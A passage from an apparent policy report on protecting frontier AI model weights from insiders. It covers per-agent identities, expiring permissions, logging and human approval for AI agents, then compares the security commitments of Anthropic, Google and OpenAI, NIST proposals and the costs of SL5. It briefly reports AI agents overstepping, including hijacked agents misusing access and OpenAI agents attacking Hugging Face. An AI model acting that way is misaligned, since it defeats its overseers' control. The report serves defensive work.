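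The solution is to let the assistant use only documents that both it and the employee may open. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, the technology chief of KloudStax, proposes this rule for any agent that does a task for one person. In the example, it would cut the number of documents the assistant can use from 100,000 to at most 6,000. The check has to happen before the assistant reads anything. Once the model has read the design document, the developer is relying on the model not to reveal its contents to an employee who can keep rephrasing the question.

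One check at the start of a conversation isn't enough, because each question may draw on different documents and the employee's rights can change. If he leaves a compartment at noon, the assistant may still hold text it retrieved for him that morning. It might also reuse a summary it wrote for a colleague with wider access. If it answers in a group channel, everyone in the channel must have the right to see the answer. If it passes the question to another agent, it must also pass on the employee's identity, or the second agent will check only the assistant's rights. NIST mentions an emerging specification, Transaction Tokens, meant to narrow authority as one agent delegates to another.

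Checking an employee's access to each document doesn't prevent an AI assistant from revealing sensitive information by combining them. The employee may be allowed to see chip bookings, a testing schedule and a list of staff transfers, none of them very sensitive. An assistant that combines all three might reveal the size and release date of an unannounced model. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data an agent has combined, and whether the user is authorised to see the resulting answer, but they don't offer a method. A developer could have the assistant refuse broad questions about unreleased models, but it would have to guess in advance which combinations of data are sensitive.

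Reading 300 documents at ten minutes each would take a person 50 hours, and opening so many might trigger an alert. An AI assistant could search them in minutes, and opening that many is normal for an assistant. The monitoring system should therefore treat those 300 documents as if the employee who asked for the search had opened them.

These checks make the assistant less useful, just as limits on internal search make search less useful. But without them, anyone who can use the assistant can query every compartment through it.

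### Giving each agent its own identity

The policy engine can check both parties only if it can tell them apart. According to NIST, people commonly share their passwords with agents, or run agents on their computers with the same permissions they have themselves. This is convenient, but it lets the agent act as the person and reach everything that person can. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. The table compares this with two easier arrangements.

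| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| It borrows the employee's login | Everything the employee can reach | Only the employee |
| It uses a powerful shared account | Everything the account can reach, whoever is asking | Only the shared account |
| It has its own identity and carries the employee's too | Only what both may reach | Both names |

Thakker would let an agent that works for the whole business run under its own identity alone, with permissions limited to its job. At an AI developer, this might be an agent that tests each new checkpoint overnight. An agent that writes code for one researcher should carry her identity as well. Thakker also separates permission to propose a change from permission to apply it, so that the agent's code goes through the same review as hers. This matters most for code that filters training data or controls access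 to the weights.

#### Rights that are narrow and expire

Agents often hold long-lived keys, which work for anyone who obtains them. Replacing a 90-day key with a 15-minute one greatly reduces how long a thief can use it, but 15 minutes is still enough to copy a design document. The developer therefore has to limit both how long each key works and what it can access.

Biometric Update describes a way to confirm and limit what an agent may do when an employee asks it for access to a dashboard. The system shows her the exact request and, once she confirms it, records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action. The permission works once and expires if the agent doesn't use it. A different dashboard needs a new confirmation. For an agent that runs experiments, the equivalent would be permission to read one named checkpoint for one job on one night.

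The agent does not need to hold the key, because a separate program, called a proxy, can attach it to each approved request. Thakker warns that neither a proxy nor a short-lived key stops a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access. Thakker also warns that a proxy that approves anything the agent sends is itself a confused deputy.

Developers also need to be able to cancel an agent's permissions quickly. Participants in a NIST workshop noted that a compromised agent may be connected to several services, so disconnecting one machine might not stop it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

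#### A responsible person and a usable log

Since an agent can't be punished, a named person should answer for what it may do and be able to stop it. If that person leaves, the developer should transfer the agent to someone else or close its account the same day. Otherwise a former employee's agent could keep working unsupervised.

A person responsible for AI agents can't approve every step they take. Someone with 40 agents that each ask for five approvals a day would face 200 decisions. NIST warns that people then approve out of habit, as they can under two-party control. At a conference in October 2026, a Customs and Border Protection adviser said a human must always be involved, but Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department doubted that agencies had the staff for it, MeriTalk reports. Rojas preferred to restrict agents' privileges and monitor the agents continuously, which suits routine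 work better. For the few requests that could expose the weights, Biometric Update recommends a confirmation that the agent can't produce itself, such as a fingerprint or a tap on a security key.

The log should show which agent acted, for whom and with what permission, and the agent must not be able to alter it. A log with both names separates a researcher's own activity from her agent's and is fairer to her if the agent does something she never asked for.

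### What NIST has proposed

NIST has no binding rules for agent identity. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), and asked for comments on the paper by Booth and colleagues. The paper proposes adapting existing standards, including NIST's own zero-trust guidance and OAuth, a widely used system for delegating access without sharing a password. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, which covers a talk by NIST's Ryan Galluzzo, reports that about 650 responses arrived by email and that most respondents preferred extending current standards to replacing them. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes issued by systems such as OAuth.

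The most specific proposals are the ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should step in when the stakes rise. An agent's permissions should stay separate from its decisions about what to try, which in zero-trust terms keeps the policy decision point outside the model. NIST concedes that current technology can't fully meet all ten principles. It plans to build example systems and publish a practice guide.

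The joint document that defines control incidents is aimed more directly at AI developers, because it covers the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. Its ten voluntary practices include least privilege, single-use infrastructure, and network access limited to approved destinations, National Law Review reports. NIST also plans guidance on incidents involving agents and is studying how logging should change, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

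These efforts may not cover the assistant that answers from closed compartments. Booth and colleagues excluded systems that only retrieve documents and write answers from them, which is all the assistant in the example does. Until NIST widens that scope, developers will have to write the rule for such assistants themselves.

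## How well developers are protected now, and what stronger protection would cost

Most of the protections that could stop an insider are voluntary, so each developer chooses its own. The best public evidence of those choices is the frameworks developers publish on how they manage severe risks from their models. These documents are mostly promises and plans, and outsiders have checked very little of what they contain.

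### What Anthropic promises

In May 2025 Anthropic judged its security by whether its weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers". This was the test for ASL-3, the set of safeguards it uses for models that could help someone with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. That month it also narrowed the range of insiders the standard had to stop. It amended a footnote to "exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders", according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). The footnote had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

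The change is short, but it matters because the new wording left out two kinds of attacker that the older wording had not ruled out, an ordinary employee bribed by a foreign service and a skilled thief with no foreign backing.

Anthropic rewrote its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February. The 8 July version separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For today's models, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it designed for a standard that didn't cover insiders recruited by states.

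Anthropic's recommendations for the industry become stricter as models become more dangerous. It thinks developers would probably need security at about SL4 for a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The strictest recommendations apply once AI systems can replace a developer's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or have doubled the pace of AI progress. The developer should then be able to argue that stolen weights won't make catastrophe significantly more likely, even if the thieves are "backed by top-tier states". It should also restrict its own people, "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic still suggests security at about SL4 for this stage, but on RAND's scale SL4 resists only the routine operations of leading states, and resisting their top-priority operations requires SL5.

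Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plan for the same threshold includes security research, central logs that AI systems search for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. Anthropic does not promise to meet any Security Level. The main exception is that if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it would delay development until it could make a strong safety case, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle, which seems a fair description of its approach to security.

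### What Google and OpenAI promise

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its security recommendations on what a model can do. For models that could seriously help with weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", its own extension of RAND's SL2. RAND's level does not cover insiders. Google's version adds measures against them and against well-resourced criminals, such as a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and reviews of training data for tampering. Google recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams.

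Google justifies the lower level for weapons-related models partly by arguing that the people who would gain most from these models lack the skill to steal them. This isn't fully convincing, because a more capable thief could sell the weights to such people or publish them. For cyberattack models, Google accepts that well-resourced states might be interested but judges that higher security would slow innovation too much.

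Google can also accept weaker security than it recommends. It may judge its security adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models, so a lax competitor could lower the standard for everyone. Google says that background checks and access restrictions already deal with the risk of insiders misusing a model without stealing it, and that it needs no further measures for now.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 lists security controls rather than security levels. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access, and limits how fast authorised staff can query the model's parameters. It says it screens and trains employees and contractors, monitors for unusual activity, and restricts outbound traffic by default when it runs models. These are sensible defences against insiders, but OpenAI doesn't say which attackers they are meant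 to stop, and the framework's security section mentions neither states nor RAND's levels.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for its most dangerous models, those that reach the "Critical" threshold, even if the company has no plans to release them. This matters for insider risk because employees can access a model long before customers can. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was strengthening monitoring and containment at every stage of training, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its Astra model might be Critical for cyberattacks (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Abdullahi wrote that the bigger test would be whether the next Preparedness Framework made these emergency measures permanent (*OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*).

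| Developer | Insiders | State attackers | Checks on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 excluded sophisticated and state-compromised insiders from May 2025 | About SL4 recommended for the industry at the novel-weapons and automated-research thresholds, not promised | Yearly outside review of procedure, outside review of some risk reports |
| Google | Extra measures in SL2+, baseline controls judged enough against misuse | SL4 recommended for models that automate AI research, if the whole field adopts it | Penetration tests and other assessments |
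| OpenAI | Screening, training, monitoring and restricted egress | None named | SOC 2 Type II audits, ISO 27001 certification, attack tests |

### What auditors have checked

Of the security evidence in these documents, OpenAI's audits come closest to being independent. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 certification confirms that the company manages information security in an organised way. Both help against carelessness, because an auditor can find that managers approved access without following their own rules. But neither tests whether the company could withstand a foreign intelligence service that had recruited someone on the company's staff. The Foundation for American Innovation compared standards of this kind with the needs of training clusters and found that a developer could meet the standards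 and still leave important gaps.

Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its risk reports on time without testing whether an engineer could copy a checkpoint. Outside experts must also review any risk report that covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information. They are supposed to judge the report's reasoning, which could include its claims about security, but this doesn't test the systems by attacking them.

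None of these documents reports an independent test against a RAND Security Level. The companies may have commissioned such tests privately, and they have good reason not to publish a list of weaknesses. They could still disclose what type of attacker the testers imitated and whether the testers reached the weights. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the commentary site AI Lab Watch asked OpenAI to say which attackers it planned to withstand and which it did not, and to share its record of incidents. Answering the first request honestly would reveal little that a spy couldn't learn from a few former employees.

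### Estimates of the level reached

The most specific outside estimate comes from Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force. In May 2025 she thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some developers much lower. Her estimate is a judgement rather than an audit result. She has direct contact with developers' security staff, which few other outsiders have, but she named no companies and gave no scores. Her task force exists to improve developers' security, so she also has some interest in their current security looking weak.

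Her estimate is well over a year old, and developers have announced new measures since. The SL5 Task Force says current best practice doesn't reach SL5, and hardly anyone disputes that.

Nevo objected that Google planned only SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures. Both companies have since answered part of this criticism, as Google's SL2+ now covers insider threats and OpenAI has listed its controls. Nevo is still right that neither company promises to withstand a determined state.

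In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, Anthropic (2026) says it hopes and expects to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". A reasonable guess is that the leading American developers can stop most criminals and many employees who act alone. Whether they could stop an employee recruited by a state is much more doubtful, and no public test would settle the question.

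### What the law requires

The law mostly requires developers to explain their security, without setting a level they must reach. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. OpenAI wrote its governance framework in response to that law. The company must keep the promises it publishes, but it decides what to promise. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

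The European Union's AI Act goes a little further by requiring adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show they comply by signing the Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter asks them to state which attackers their defences should stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. OpenAI's published framework summarises the longer one it keeps under the code, so the full version may name attackers that the summary leaves out.

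The code seems to have influenced what developers publish. OpenAI and Google both use the phrase "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", which comes from the code. But an EU regulator can't easily tell from such a phrase how many engineers can copy the weights. Neither the code nor SB 53 requires an outside auditor to certify that a developer has reached SL3, SL4 or any other level on RAND's scale.

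### How long SL5 would take

The SL5 Task Force wants designs, chips and buildings prepared in advance so that a developer could switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. It doesn't ask developers to adopt SL5 now. In May 2025 Thiergart hoped to create this option within three years, and the draft standard of March 2026 gives a date of 2028 or 2029.

That may be too late for the models the task force worries about most. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happened, and the SL5 option became available at the start of 2028, a developer would have such a model for more than a year before SL5 was running. The task force expects automated AI research to arrive before SL5 unless something changes.

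Even less ambitious work may miss that date. Anthropic has a long list of ordinary security improvements, recently extended to cover the physical security of its data centres, and aims to finish a strong majority of them by 1 July 2027. Working through such a list is a realistic way to improve security, since attackers look for the weakest point, but Anthropic could complete basic protections several months after its models become much more valuable to steal.

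#### Anthropic's trial of extreme security

Anthropic has run the only public trial of how such security would affect a developer's daily work. In February 2026 it proposed a small "mock secure research environment" that would imitate isolated networks, limited remote connections and strict physical security, and show how much they would reduce productivity. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company promised in April to produce an inventory of components and a first analysis of costs by 15 May. Ten days before that deadline, it moved the date to 30 September to free people for the ordinary improvements.

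Anthropic also said in May that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path" within the next one to two years. By October it was somewhat more positive. It had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them, listed the controls it would need, and begun putting some of those into production, but it had given the physical controls little attention. It plans to run some finished models in isolated environments soon.

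These statements are compatible if running a finished model is easier to isolate than research. A finished model does roughly the same thing all day, whereas researchers constantly bring in new code and data. Anthropic's plan also partly answers Thiergart's question of whether a developer could keep serving users under SL5, though an isolated environment is only one of SL5's requirements.

The public version of the roadmap doesn't include a figure for lost productivity, which would be the most useful result. The related project produced a working defence sooner. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which would help expose an insider who had swapped in a corrupted copy. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, and this has already caught one rare, harmless error.

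### What SL5 would cost

Nevo's proposal contains the main published cost figure, which is tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 data centres. Nevo wants the White House to lead a national security sprint of two to three years, covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and security operations. Government agencies would first study whether existing sites could be converted, then fund small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. The full-scale data centres would follow. The government would own these and companies would help to run them, as they do at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

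The figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate with no published breakdown. It combines the cost of security with the cost of chips, power and buildings, which a data centre needs whether or not it is secure. For a $30 billion site, for example, the extra cost of SL5 would be $3 billion if security accounted for a tenth of the total and $15 billion if it accounted for half. A developer deciding what to build needs to know this extra cost, as well as the cost of slower research, which the figure doesn't include.

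Lower security levels take much less time to reach. RAND designed its SL3 controls for developers to adopt within six to twelve months. A developer that hasn't reached SL3 has little reason to wait until the SL5 debate is settled, since it will need most of the SL3 controls whatever the outcome.

### The argument that delay helps thieves

Supporters of faster action argue that if developers wait until a model is strategically important, a rival may steal it before they can protect it. Nevo adds that attackers tend to use new AI tools quickly, while defenders have to test and approve them first. Thiergart gave an early example from May 2025, when someone used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the world's computing depends on.

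Little historical evidence supports this argument. No theft of a frontier model's weights had become public by December 2025, and Chinese developers have other ways to catch up, including distillation and their own research. No developer is known to have lost its lead because of a spy. Defenders can also use AI tools to find and fix flaws, so it isn't clear that attackers will gain more from these tools than defenders will over several years.

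The case for preparing early is stronger, because tamper-resistant chips take years to design and make. If there is even a moderate chance that a developer will need them in 2028, work on them has to start now. This supports paying now to make SL5 possible later, but it doesn't show that any developer should adopt SL5 today.

### The argument that security helps faster rivals

Critics of strict security worry that a careful developer will fall behind a careless one. Anthropic gave this reason for no longer promising to meet an absolute safety standard on its own. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Google says its recommended levels would have limited social value unless the whole field adopted them. Thiergart, who wants SL5, agrees that separating work as strictly as is typical in secret government programmes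 would reduce AI developers' productivity too much.

The disagreement depends on how much strict security would slow research and how much it would lower the chance of theft. As a rough calculation, suppose a developer would lose 12 months of its lead if a rival stole its best model, and strict security would slow its research by 10 per cent for three years, a loss of 3.6 months. If only the race matters, the security is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of theft by more than 30 percentage points. With a slowdown of 3 per cent, the threshold falls to 9 points, and with a slowdown of 25 per cent it rises to 75. These slowdowns are invented, since no developer has published a real one. Counting the harm that a stolen model could do to everybody else would make security worthwhile at a smaller reduction.

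Google's argument is sound for models that are about equally capable. If five companies have models that could help terrorists and one model leaks, strong security at the other four does little good. The argument is much weaker for a developer with a clear lead. A state that wants the best model can't get it from another company, so the leader's security protects its advantage even if no other company improves its own.

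Commercial pressure still discourages stronger security. Nevo points out that if a foreign state planted a backdoor in an American model for use in a war, the company's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. A company that spent heavily to prevent this would bear the cost alone and lose ground to competitors that didn't, which is a good reason for public money or a rule that binds every developer. Thiergart has suggested rewarding developers that reach SL4 or SL5, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations, which would reduce the cost of getting there first.

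### What only governments can supply

Companies can't obtain some of what SL5 requires. Intelligence agencies can learn that a foreign service has targeted a particular employee, as Western officials apparently did before they warned Twitter about the employee Saudi Arabia had recruited. Nevo notes that the American government has also kept some tamper-protection technology to itself. He proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA test important AI systems every three months by attacking them, using unknown software flaws, break-ins and insiders' credentials. Commercial testers can't legally or practically imitate all of this.

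Developers have wanted this kind of cooperation for some time. In *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic proposed treating frontier developers like companies in critical sectors such as finance, so that they could share information about attackers with one another and with the government. This arrangement would require far less government control than Nevo's data centres would.

Clearances are a less convincing example of what governments can offer. Thiergart considers the American clearance process too slow for AI companies and says they can't wait for an entirely American staff. She informally estimates that a very high proportion of their technical employees are foreign. Nevo wants the government to help design a faster screening process, with exceptions in employment law if necessary, and cites the rules for nuclear power plants as a precedent. But AI researchers often change projects and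 employers, whereas plant operators need a stable workforce with well-defined jobs.

Developers therefore need governments for foreign intelligence, realistic attacks and some hardware. They can take most measures against ordinary insiders, such as stopping staff from keeping weights on their laptops, without government help.

### Secrecy and concentrated power

A government that guards the most capable models also gains some control over them. Under Nevo's plan, the government would own the most secure data centres and limit physical access to vetted people. He also suggests that the pilot sites could run models for government clients and, in an emergency, take in a company's model that turned out to be critical after training. He doesn't explain who would decide what counts as an emergency, or how the company would get its model back.

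Events in 2026 showed that this concern is reasonable. Anthropic suspended two of its models worldwide for about two weeks because of Commerce Department export controls, and a Pentagon official used its staff's foreign ties against it in a court dispute. Neither case involved a secure data centre, but an agency that also owned the building would have had more leverage over the company.

Secrecy could weaken outside checks too. Anthropic promises that outside reviewers of its risk reports will see everything except what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. If the government classified the details of a model's security, Anthropic could not share them with a reviewer who lacked a clearance, and that reviewer would have to take the most important claims on trust. Staff who told the public about a problem would risk prosecution as well as dismissal.

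Leaving everything to companies also concentrates power, since a few executives then control the models and choose who watches them. Anthropic recognises this danger in recommending that controls bind even the chief executive, but a chief executive can obstruct such controls more easily than an agency with its own budget can. The government could provide threat intelligence and test attacks immediately, because neither requires it to own anything. Government-owned training sites are much harder to reverse. Before Congress pays for them, it could require the pilot sites to publish how much security slows the work, and give cleared inspectors independent of both the agency and the company the right to report to Congress.
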